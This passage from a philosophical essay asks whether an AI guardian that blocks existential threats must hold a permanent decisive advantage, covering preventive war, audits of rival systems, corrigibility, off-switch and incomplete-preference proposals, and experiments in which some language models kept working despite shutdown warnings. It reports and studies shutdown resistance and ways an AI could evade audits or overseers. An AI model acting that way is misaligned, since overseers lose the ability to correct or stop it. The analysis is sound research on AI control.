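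The situations seem very likely to arise eventually, especially if the singleton is permanent. Suppose the chance of a pandemic or another natural disaster that threatens humanity but spares the singleton is only 1 per cent per decade. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. A defender who thinks the singleton's advantage will last forever cannot dismiss rare events on the grounds that they will not happen soon.

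The mandates would also lead to different preparations before any disaster. A threat-blocker has a reason to stock vaccines, track asteroids and protect the food supply, while a self-defender has none unless it needs the people who would benefit. An inspector could see this difference in the singleton's budget even if nothing went wrong for centuries.

The reply is stronger when the singleton cannot recognise its situation. A threat-blocker that cannot tell a benign rival from a hostile one may treat both as hostile, and so behave exactly like a rival-preventer towards them. A pandemic doesn't create the same difficulty, because the threat-blocker has a reason to distribute the vaccine even if it doesn't know whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

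Outsiders may find the mandates harder to tell apart than the singleton does. A self-defender that still depended on human workers might vaccinate everyone to prevent a revolt, and the public would mistake it for a threat-blocker. Its budget would also look like a threat-blocker's. People might discover its real mandate only after robots had replaced the workers, when it was too late for people to do anything about it. This is a serious reason to doubt that drafters could ever verify a singleton's mandate, but it depends on the mandates being different, because otherwise the self-defender would have nothing to hide.

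## The case of a powerful rival that means no harm

A pure threat-blocker leaves a rival alone if it knows that the rival is benign, but a real blocker could rarely be sure. It might watch a foreign state or a competing AI grow stronger every year, hear that nobody there means any harm, and have to decide whether to step in. It would also have to decide early, because its best chance to suppress the rival comes before the rival can override it. After that, the rival would probably win a fight.

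### What a rival could do and what it would do

A mandate to block every existential threat could mean either that no such threat ever succeeds, or that none could succeed, whatever other agents come to want. Suppose that on any day for 40 years, a tenant could take the fire warden's keys and burn the building down, but he never wants to, and the building never burns. The warden has done her job on the first reading but failed every day on the second, because the building's safety depended on the tenant's goodwill.

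The first premise of the reduction argument needs the second reading, since only that reading excludes a benign rival. Drafters have a reason to prefer it, because they write a mandate before anyone knows how events will turn out and may not want humanity's survival to depend on a foreign government's goodwill.

However, the second reading also excludes the guardian if applied evenly. A machine that can defeat every state on Earth could destroy humanity if it wanted to, so everyone's safety would depend on its goodwill. The drafters could make an exception for the guardian because they have tested it and trust its aims. They would then be relying on what an agent *would* do, and would have to explain why they disregard similar evidence about a rival. A defender could answer that trusting one powerful agent is safer than trusting two. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much risk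 each agent adds, and a blocker can weigh that risk against the risk of suppressing the rival.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose that suppressing a benign rival carries a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, perhaps through an escalating war, and that success permanently removes the danger from that rival. Tolerating the rival carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. A state would pose roughly that risk if it changed government every ten years and one government in a hundred would cause or shelter a catastrophe. The table shows the total risk after different periods, first if the yearly risk stays the same and then if it falls steadily, halving every 20 years, as trust and inspections improve.

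| Years from now | Suppress now | Tolerate, constant risk | Tolerate, risk halving every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 51 | 5% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 5% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 5% | 18.1% | 2.8% |

With a constant yearly risk, toleration is safer for about 51 years and more dangerous after that. A threat-blocker that cares equally about every century would therefore suppress the rival. With a falling risk, the total risk never exceeds about 2.8 per cent, so toleration is safer however far ahead the blocker looks. But if the yearly risk took more than about 36 years to halve, the total would eventually exceed 5 per cent and toleration would become more dangerous.

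An agent whose mandate is to keep a decisive strategic advantage would suppress the rival in every version, even if the rival posed no danger to anyone. It would lose its advantage by tolerating the rival and have a good chance of keeping it by attacking. Keeping the advantage and blocking threats are therefore different mandates by the identity test.

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows the same difference. The United States is about to build an ASI and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A state concerned above all with its own security treats those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds the ASI. A threat-blocker would count Chinese dominance only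 if it permanently ruined humanity's future. If Chinese dominance would not do that, and a Chinese ASI also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the threat-blocker would hold back, because the risk would be 2 per cent instead of the 10 per cent risk from building.

Nobody can measure the risk of suppression, but it could easily be high. An attacker might hope to keep the war small by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons, as Katzke and Futerman point out, but it could not be sure the other side would do the same. They cite a war game about a race to ASI in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

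### Changing intentions and inherited power

The best reason to suppress a benign rival is that it may not stay benign. A peaceful government can lose an election, and the next one gets the same weapons. An AI's owners can retrain it to have new aims, or somebody can steal it. So the blocker would have to prepare for everyone who might ever control the rival's power.

ASI could make an unwelcome succession more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who control a state's ASI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Success in building an ASI for defence might therefore make a democracy less trustworthy. The yearly risk in the calculation would then rise instead of falling, which would strengthen the case for suppression.

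Somebody can retrain the blocker too, and its operators can also stage a coup. If these dangers are as great for the blocker as for its rival, they are a reason to worry about either of them holding supreme power alone.

### Fearon's commitment problem

Even if the rival's intentions never change, the blocker may be unable to rely on its promises. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find an agreement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they can still fail for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or determination and an incentive to bluff, or they may have no way to commit to keeping an agreement.

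His model of preventive war concerns the second problem. Suppose a blocker and a growing rival divide the world's resources, worth 1 in total, every year. Each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so owning everything forever is worth 10. The rival would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 in any later year. The winner takes everything, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1.

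1. If they fight now, the blocker can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the rival 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.
2. If they agree that the rival will get 30 per cent of the resources forever, the blocker gets 7 and the rival gets 3. Both prefer this to war.
3. From next year, however, the blocker could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war. The rival can therefore demand 90 per cent of the resources, and the blocker will give in.
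4. The most the rival can offer now is to let the blocker have everything this year. The blocker would get 1 this year and, after discounting, 0.9 for all the years that follow, a total of 1.9.
5. The blocker therefore attacks now, although both sides know of an agreement that would have been better for them.

In general, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the value of next year relative to this one, p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

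Fearon sees the same problem in Europe in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press its advantage in the Balkans. But nobody could have made Russia keep the promise once it was stronger, so there was little point in offering it. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to ASI and concludes that such problems contribute to a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state has built ASI.

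Fearon's model gives a threat-blocker less reason to attack than it first seems to. In the model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. A threat-blocker whose share of the world's resources fell from 70 to 10 per cent would not mind as long as it could still stop catastrophes, and a benign rival would gain nothing by breaking a promise not to cause one. An agent that wants to stay supreme, however, loses exactly what the declining state loses, so the model gives it a much stronger reason to attack.

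In the model, both sides also know each other's motives, and those motives never change. The model therefore cannot support the argument that a benign rival might turn hostile, although Fearon accepts that uncertainty about motives matters in practice.

The commitment problem returns if the rival is careless. The rival may have no wish to cause a catastrophe but still want to run a physics experiment that it considers safe and the threat-blocker considers dangerous. It could promise not to run the experiment and then run it anyway once it was strong enough. The threat-blocker might reasonably attack such a rival before it became that strong.

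A policy of suppressing every rival might also make benign ones dangerous. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep one. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 10 to 90 per cent, peace can hold without outside enforcement only if the damage war would do to the two sides together equals at least 80 per cent of the value of what they are disputing. Powell (2006) argues that this problem and the problem of preventive war share the same basic mechanism. A rival that knew the blocker attacked everyone who grew strong would have good reason to hide its progress, or to strike first, even if it had wanted only to be left alone.

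### Kant on a neighbour's growing power

Fearon explains why states attack growing neighbours, but the philosopher Immanuel Kant considered when they have a right to do so. In section 56 of *The Science of Right*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he gives a state a "right of prevention" if another state prepares for war or merely makes a "formidable increase" in its power by acquiring territory. In his view, a strong neighbour can wrong a weaker country just by being so strong, and in a state of nature the weaker country may attack.

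This seems to be what a defender of suppression needs, since the right doesn't depend on the neighbour's intentions. But the right exists only in a state of nature, where, as Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains, states have no common legal authority to appeal to. Ordinary states might have such an authority under a singleton, but the singleton and a rival able to override it would not, because nobody could enforce a judgment against either of them. Kant's condition could therefore still apply to those two.

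Kant describes an injury to the weaker country, but a blocker with a decisive advantage is the stronger neighbour. His argument would therefore let the benign rival attack the blocker, and the blocker could use the argument only after falling behind.

Kant also makes this right the foundation of the balance of power, which a permanent decisive advantage would abolish. In the next section of the book, he rules out wars of subjugation, because a state may fight to keep what belongs to it but not to gain a position from which it threatens others. A blocker that disarmed every possible rival would hold such a position. Kant therefore gives states a reason to resist a neighbour that is becoming supreme, but not a reason for a guardian to stay supreme.

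### Verification and binding promises

A blocker that cannot simply trust its rival may be able to check what the rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman describe the decision to build ASI as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Inspections could make each state confident enough to hold back.

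Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Energy use, supply chains or the movements of researchers might also reveal a secret project. But it seems doubtful that an ASI project would be easy to distinguish if the datacentres that serve ordinary customers can also train the most advanced systems.

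Inspectors can find out what a rival is building more easily than what its leaders will want in 20 years. They cannot prove that a powerful state will stay benign, but they can warn the blocker when something changes. That warning helps only if the blocker can still act on it, and it may be unable to if the rival has already overtaken it.

An AI's aims may be easier to inspect than a government's. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the major powers first agree on a text setting out the watchman's duties. They should then be able to see enough of its training to confirm that it learned to follow that text and that nobody built in a hidden way to control it. A benign rival could offer the blocker the same access. Nobody yet knows whether such checks could reveal a superintelligence's real aims, but if the blocker trusted its own aims because of these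 checks, it would have some reason to accept them as evidence of a rival's aims.

The rival could also make its promises harder to break. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a public statement, since a state that broke its word would lose credibility, but they consider this a fairly weak device. A strong one would change the state's incentives so that keeping its promise was its best choice whatever the other side did. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength, because this could save it from attack. Similarly, European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains.

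A rival AI might give the blocker control of the power stations that supply half the AI's datacentres. If this left the AI too weak to override the blocker, the promise would be secure, but the AI would no longer be a rival. If it only made overriding the blocker slower and harder, the AI would still be a rival, and the yearly risk in the calculation would be lower. Binding promises can therefore make a benign rival safer to tolerate, but they satisfy a keeper of advantage only if they remove the rival's power altogether.

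One reader of Neyman's proposal doubted that the obstacle was technical. The reader thought states could already make very strong commitments but don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. This could be a serious problem for an agreement meant to last for centuries, since neither side could list everything it might later regret giving up.

### A rival as a check on the blocker

A benign rival can also prevent catastrophes by stopping the blocker if it goes wrong. Suppose that a blocker without a rival has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe by mistake, and that a rival would stop three out of four such mistakes. If the blocker tolerates the rival, the total risk is 0.15 per cent a year, with 0.1 per cent from the rival and 0.05 per cent from the blocker. If it suppresses the rival, the risk is 5 per cent immediately and 0.2 per cent a year afterwards,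 which is worse over any period. In general, suppression cannot reduce the total risk if the rival prevents more risk each year than it adds.

This benefit comes from the same power that makes the rival dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, to reduce the harm if things go wrong. Those societies could show people a better way to live, but they couldn't stop the singleton if it refused to learn from them. Only an agent able to override the singleton could stop it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power has some of this ability because it can sabotage the other's AI projects.

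Neyman considers an arrangement that includes such a rival. If the United States and China could not agree on one watchman, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw the rest of the world. He leaves open what would happen if the American watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to stop it from intervening. The example shows that a rival able to stop a watchman's mistakes can also stop it when it is right.

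A reader suggested giving the watchmen separate territories, so that people could move to whichever had the rules they preferred. This might prevent some quarrels, but it would be a poor way to stop existential threats. If one watchman allowed research on dangerous viruses, a pandemic that began in its territory could spread to all the others.

### Auditing a competing ASI

Neyman's watchman may audit a competing ASI instead of preventing it, perhaps with extensive oversight of its training. The audit tests what the ASI would do, so it seems to allow a benign rival.

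Such an audit could change a threat-blocker's decision. Suppose that one in ten competing ASIs would eventually cause a catastrophe and that suppressing any of them carries a 5 per cent risk. Without an audit, the threat-blocker would suppress them all. If an audit catches nine out of ten dangerous ASIs and wrongly fails one in 20 safe ones, only about 1.2 per cent of those that pass are dangerous, so the threat-blocker would tolerate them. A keeper of advantage would still suppress any that could override it, because its mandate doesn't depend on whether they are safe.

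Whether an audited ASI is still a rival depends on what the audit does to it.

| What the blocker does | Is the ASI outside its control? | Can the ASI override it? | Is the ASI a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the ASI's aims, then leaves it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the ASI's abilities below its own | Yes | No | No |
| Has the ASI trained to obey it | No | Only if the training fails | No, unless the training fails |

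Only the first kind of audit is an alternative to preventing rivals. The other two prevent them by limiting or recruiting the ASI, though both are much gentler than destroying it. Neyman's audit checks an ASI's aims, but he also expects the watchman to stay ahead of every other AI. The ASIs that pass his audit could become very powerful without ever catching up with the watchman. They would mostly not be rivals, so his proposal does not show that a blocker can do its job while tolerating a rival.

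His test would also remove the ASIs most useful as a check on the watchman. An honest ASI that would shut down a malfunctioning watchman without following the agreed procedures would fail the audit, because the watchman has to prevent such a shutdown. Drafters who wanted to keep this check could assign the audit to someone other than the watchman and test only whether the ASI would cause or shelter a catastrophe.

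Letting an audited ASI overtake the threat-blocker would still be risky. A more capable ASI might be able to pass an audit that it should have failed, and auditing it would get harder as its lead grew. A threat-blocker that doubts its own audits might therefore limit other ASIs' abilities. While that doubt lasted, the threat-blocker would act much like a keeper of advantage, but better audits would give it a reason to raise the limit.

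### A rival with the same values

In the extreme case, the blocker and its rival want exactly the same things. The rival could override the blocker but would have no reason to unless the blocker made a mistake. This looks like the clearest counterexample to the reduction argument, because the blocker can stop every threat without being stronger than the rival.

The defender can reply by appealing to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. He writes that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would form an "agency" in his broad sense, and would be a singleton. On this view, the blocker and the like-minded rival are parts of one agency that has no rival. Together they may hold a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else, so blocking threats and keeping the advantage coincide again.

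The reply counts the blocker and its rival as one agency, which changes who holds the advantage. The original claim was that a blocker must be able to defeat every agent outside its control, but the blocker in this example does not control its rival and might lose to it. Counting the two together preserves the equivalence, but it no longer follows that a blocker has to keep everyone else weaker than itself. Two guardians with the same values, for example, could leave each other's weapons, research and territory alone.

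Bostrom's definition of one agency also covers very few benign rivals. A foreign state may be determined to prevent existential catastrophes and still disagree with the blocker about trade, religion and borders. The two do not have fundamentally the same values, so they are not one agency under it, but the blocker may still be able to tolerate the state safely.

Even agents with the same values can come into conflict if they disagree about facts. Two kings who both want to rule Milan may go to war over it, but their goals only sound the same, since each wants the city for himself. Two guardians who both want humanity to survive do share a goal, yet they might disagree about whether releasing a contagious vaccine would stop a plague or start another. If one tried to release it and the other tried to stop it, one could override the other.

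If one guardian's values later changed, the pair would stop being a single agency, and the other guardian would have a rival even though nobody had built a new weapon or gained territory. If the two guardians were equally strong, neither had a decisive strategic advantage over the other even while they agreed.

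## The case of a blocker that does not defend itself

A blocker that tolerates strong rivals might still fight anyone who tries to switch it off. According to the reduction argument it must, because a disabled blocker stops nothing. But the sprinkler system in the apartment block puts out fires in every flat, even though the caretaker can close its valve. Three arrangements could work like this on a larger scale. The blocker could resist nobody, resist outsiders but yield to authorised overseers, or leave its defence to other people, who guard it or replace it when somebody breaks it.

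### A blocker that resists nobody

Anyone planning a catastrophe would first remove a blocker that does not resist. A cult, for example, could switch it off and then release a plague. Strictly speaking, the cult would not have overridden the blocker, because the blocker did not resist. But the plague would still spread, so a defender of the first premise should reword it to require that no one be able to stop the blocker, whether or not it resists.

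This objection applies only to threats that somebody plans, because an asteroid or a bat virus does not disable the blocker first. The planner must also be able to reach the blocker. If the blocker were a set of satellites too distant for any state's missiles, nobody could remove it, even though it had no weapons and took no precautions. Some protection also lasts after the blocker is gone. If a blocker vaccinated everyone against a family of viruses last year, switching it off today won't make people vulnerable to those viruses again.

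Quick replacement can also defeat the objection. Suppose a cult needs ten weeks to make a plague, a working blocker finds any such laboratory within two weeks, and people can install a new blocker a week after losing the old one. Each removal gains the cult three weeks at most. To finish the plague, it would have to remove one blocker after another while everybody was looking for the culprit. Software is easy to replace because anyone with a copy can run it, but cameras and robots take longer.

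If the plague is ready before the cult strikes, however, a gap of one afternoon is enough to release it. A blocker that doesn't resist therefore can't be sure of stopping every threat, although it might make catastrophes much rarer. It could also raise an alarm whenever somebody switched it off, which would warn others without hindering anyone who had a good reason to switch it off.

### Corrigibility

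Most proposals for an AI that accepts shutdown have it yield to particular people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it should

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the damage; and
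4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

A corrigible blocker can still resist some attacks. If the cult tried to seize the shutdown button and lock the programmers out, the fourth condition would give the blocker a reason to stop the cult. The blocker would be protecting the programmers' control over it, though an observer might see this as self-defence.

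A goal that produces this behaviour is hard to write down. Suppose a blocker expects to score 100 points by carrying on. If it gets only 50 points for shutting down when someone presses a button, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it gets 150, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something frightening. Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a technique that continually adjusts the score for shutdown to equal the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent then won't give up even a few points just to change the chance of a press.

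The technique has two faults that would matter a great deal in a guardian. The agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey the button, so a guardian might shut down on command while thousands of robots it built kept running. The agent also acts as if the button will never be pressed. In one example, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Because it assumes the button won't be pressed, it treats heads as certain once the arm is built, and so values building the arm at 10 points. A guardian with the same fault might arrange to switch itself off whenever an epidemic began.

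Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their conditions. They also thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and then try to restrain it with penalties, since a clever agent would look for ways around the penalties.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for an agent that has its own reason not to disable its off switch. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human allows the action when it would help her and switches the robot off when it wouldn't, waiting is on average at least as good for the robot as the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

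Suppose a blocker is considering an intervention, such as destroying a suspicious laboratory. The intervention is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, where the loss might come from destroying the only source of a vaccine against a deadly virus. The expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 if the blocker acts alone, and 9.5 if it defers to an overseer who stops only bad interventions. The table shows what happens if someone or something else can stop the blocker.

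| What can stop the intervention | Good interventions stopped | Bad interventions stopped | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the blocker acts alone | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |
| A perfect overseer | 0% | 100% | 9.5 |
| An overcautious overseer | 40% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Lightning that strikes at random | 40% | 40% | 2.7 |
| A cult that wants a catastrophe | 100% | 0% | −5 |

A blocker does better by deferring to an overseer who stops every bad intervention than by acting alone, as long as the overseer stops less than about 53 per cent of the good ones. The blocker has no reason to expose itself to the lightning or the cult, because neither helps it avoid mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise distinguish a human's decision to switch the robot off from a lightning strike, because only the human's decision gives the robot information about the action. A blocker could therefore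 resist outsiders and yield to overseers without valuing its own survival.

But the blocker's deference depends on its opinion of the overseers, and this could become a problem as the blocker improves. If better sensors cut the chance of a bad intervention from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, acting alone is worth 9.89, and a perfect overseer raises that only to 9.99. Deferring is then worse if the overseer stops more than 1 per cent of the good interventions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. A superintelligent guardian might see its overseers in much the same way as the car should see the toddler.

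Making the blocker less sure of itself would help only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking for permission and be too inefficient to be useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to include private information, which can also give an AI an incentive to avoid shutdown. A blocker with worldwide surveillance would have a lot of private information. It could show the overseers its evidence, but they might not understand it in time.

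Uncertainty also helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a guardian might be unsure where the next plague will come from but quite sure that locking everybody indoors is an acceptable way to prevent it.

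### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that would accept shutdown even if it had a low opinion of the people ordering the shutdown. It would have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, where a life ends when the agent receives a shutdown signal. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent always chooses one option over the other. If it lacks a preference, it chooses at random.

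Such preferences are incomplete, as people's preferences can be. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent is an extreme case, because no improvement to a longer life, however great, makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent never sacrifices anything merely to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Suppose a guardian can use all its robots to search for dangerous laboratories or divert a few to guard its off switch. If it diverts none, the guardian will have found more laboratories by the time it is shut down, whatever day that is. It therefore leaves the switch unguarded, although guarding it might have given the guardian many more years to search.

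The agent can still protect itself from other kinds of harm. Thornley describes a rubbish-collecting robot that expects a shutdown signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or none, which averages two. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it is certain to do three, so it waits. A guardian of this type could dodge missiles and repair its power stations but still obey a shutdown signal.

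The guardian would also obey a thief who stole the signal. It would not protect the signal just to stay switched on, so the overseers would have to protect it themselves, and their security would matter as much as the guardian's.

Thornley admits that the agent may also be reckless. In one example, honest work earns the user $1 and leaves the agent a 99 per cent chance of surviving to earn another $100. Theft earns $2 but leaves only a 1 per cent chance of surviving. The agent steals because theft earns more for each possible length of its life, even though it lowers the expected total from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is reasonable for a financial assistant, but a guardian that provoked its own shutdown could leave the world unprotected during retraining.

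Critics doubt that the preferences would stay incomplete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how an agent might arrange for somebody to press the button in some cases where things would otherwise go badly, and prevent an equal number of presses in cases where things could go well. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, but the overseers would no longer decide when to press. A commenter replies that resisting shutdown uses resources, so the agent already prefers not to resist, and that completing its missing preferences would not reverse that preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers a related objection from John Wentworth and David Lorell that such agents choose strategies worse than others available to them.

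In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) worries more about performance. He discusses agents trained on Thornley's principle to collect coins on a small grid. A game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, but an agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long one offers. A guardian that cared this little about how long it lasts might be easy to stop, but it would also pass up easy chances to protect people for longer.

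### Tests of language models

Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, tested whether 13 leading language models accept shutdown. They gave the models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

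A team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions also explained how to comply, or if the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the tests provide little evidence about shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake, because no model in them could cause significant harm. They are also a poor guide to guardians, because a model that gives up a maths problem loses very little, whereas a guardian might believe that obeying would let a plague escape.

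### Leaving the defence to others

A blocker that needs protection may not have to protect itself. The caretaker can put a lock on the room with the sprinkler valve, and a dozen governments could station soldiers around a blocker's datacentres. One version of Neyman's night watchman would rely on diplomacy because countries might refuse to give it the means to shoot down missiles. It would depend on those countries for protection.

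The soldiers who guard the blocker answer to governments, which can order them to stand aside. If the soldiers would instead fight anyone who tried to close the blocker down, a defender of the reduction argument could rightly say that the real blocker is the whole system, including the soldiers, and that this system defends itself. The machine's own mandate can leave out self-defence altogether, and the people who drafted it can decide each year whether the machine still deserves protection.

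Replacement is different because nobody has to protect any particular blocker. Suppose 20 countries each keep a working copy and any one copy can do the whole job. If an attacker destroys 19, the last can still do the job, and the country that keeps it has been warned. The arrangement fails if a rival can destroy all 20 at once or persuade all 20 countries to close them. So it still requires limits on what a rival can do, but nobody needs to be able to defeat the rival in a war.

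### The integrity clause

Under its integrity clause, Neyman's watchman yields only to the agreed procedures and resists other attempts to change or retire it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that amending its duties or retiring it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. The paper also suggests that the rules not name the United States or China, because they may not be important a century later.

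The clause lets the major powers jointly command the watchman, which keeps its advantage over everybody else. Bolivia, for example, still could not switch it off. The clause's effect depends on what the major powers may order. If they could only shut the watchman down, they would have a veto over it and could not use it to conquer anyone. But they can also amend its duties. They could agree to make it collect taxes for them all over the world, and no other country could stop it. Under the clause, the major powers therefore have a decisive strategic advantage together, though none of them has it alone.

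They would keep it only while the watchman obeyed, because by design they couldn't defeat the watchman by force if it stopped obeying.

The number of votes needed for a shutdown matters too. Suppose there are five major powers. If the watchman malfunctions, each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a shutdown. In an ordinary year, each has a 2 per cent chance of wanting one for a bad reason, such as clearing the way for an invasion. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

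| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a malfunctioning watchman | Chance per year of a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | Under 0.01% |
| All five | 59% | Almost zero |

On these invented figures, a consensus rule protects the watchman well but makes it hard to remove when it fails, and a majority rule would do much better. However, it is doubtful that the powers' votes would be independent. A malfunctioning watchman might favour two of the powers, and both would then refuse to vote against it. It might also mislead all five, since they would depend on it for much of their information about the world.

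Goertzel's Nanny has a much larger group of overseers. It is inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose, which could stop it from resisting a shutdown that most people wanted. But the Nanny itself would have to estimate what the majority thought, and nobody could force it to hold a vote.

### When the blocker becomes the threat

Suppose a blocker is about to release a contagious vaccine that it believes is safe but that will make everyone infertile. The blocker is now the existential threat. If only shutting it down will stop the release, a blocker mandated only to block threats would accept shutdown, while one mandated only to defend itself would resist. A blocker with both mandates would have contradictory instructions, so the people drafting them would have to say which takes priority.

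The blocker may not know that it is dangerous, but an order to stop can tell it something. Thorstad points out that a shutdown request is a credible signal that carrying on may end in catastrophe. Imagine that the blocker puts the chance of a fatal flaw in its vaccine at 1 per cent. It believes its overseers would order a shutdown with probability 0.8 if there were a flaw and 0.05 if there were none. After the order arrives, the chance of a flaw is

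(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 per cent.

If shutting down would leave the world unguarded for a month, with a 2 per cent risk of some other catastrophe, the mandate favours carrying on before the order and shutting down after it. If the overseers gave such orders at random, the order would leave the estimate at 1 per cent, and the mandate would favour carrying on even after the order.

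If a blocker found the flaw itself and could not trust itself to stop, it should ask people to switch it off. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem includes the condition that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops this condition, which allows the blocker to make such a request. An agent with Thornley's preferences could abandon the vaccine if it preferred lives without such harm, but it would not sacrifice anything just to be shut down sooner.

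None of this helps if the blocker's aims have drifted and it now values staying in charge. The original mandate would still favour removing the blocker, but the blocker would no longer be following that mandate. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from research on corrigibility that nothing built into an agent can guarantee it will stop. It recommends limiting in advance what the agent may do, and adding outside layers of control that work without the agent's cooperation.

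An outside layer might be a separate organisation that could cut the power to all the singleton's datacentres. A pure self-defender would try to dismantle the layer as soon as it could. A threat-blocker would have a reason to leave it in place if the layer was more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to be misused. But if the organisation could stop the blocker even when the blocker resisted, the drafters would have deliberately created a rival.

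## Whether the advantage has to be permanent

The third premise of the reduction argument equates being impossible to override for as long as the mandate runs with having a *permanent* decisive strategic advantage. Even if being impossible to override did amount to ruling the world, the mandate would require a permanent advantage only if it ran forever. If the mandate ends, nobody has to force out a blocker that follows it.

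One agent would need to keep its advantage forever only if two further claims were true. The first is that threats requiring a blocker will never end, since otherwise the job would eventually be finished. The second is that no successor could take over, since otherwise the first blocker could step down, just as fire wardens in an apartment block can take turns on night duty.

A threat might also persist without anyone needing the power to block it. For example, people might always be able to engineer a deadly virus, but if every building had cheap sensors and air sterilisers, an outbreak could die out without anyone controlling laboratories.

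### A blocker that should retire after 141 years

Suppose that without a blocker the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1 per cent a year at first and halves every 25 years, as people get better at protecting themselves. A blocker would stop every one of these threats, but it has a constant 0.02 per cent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, which would itself be a catastrophe. The two yearly risks are equal after t years, when

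2^(t/25) = 1 / 0.02 = 50,

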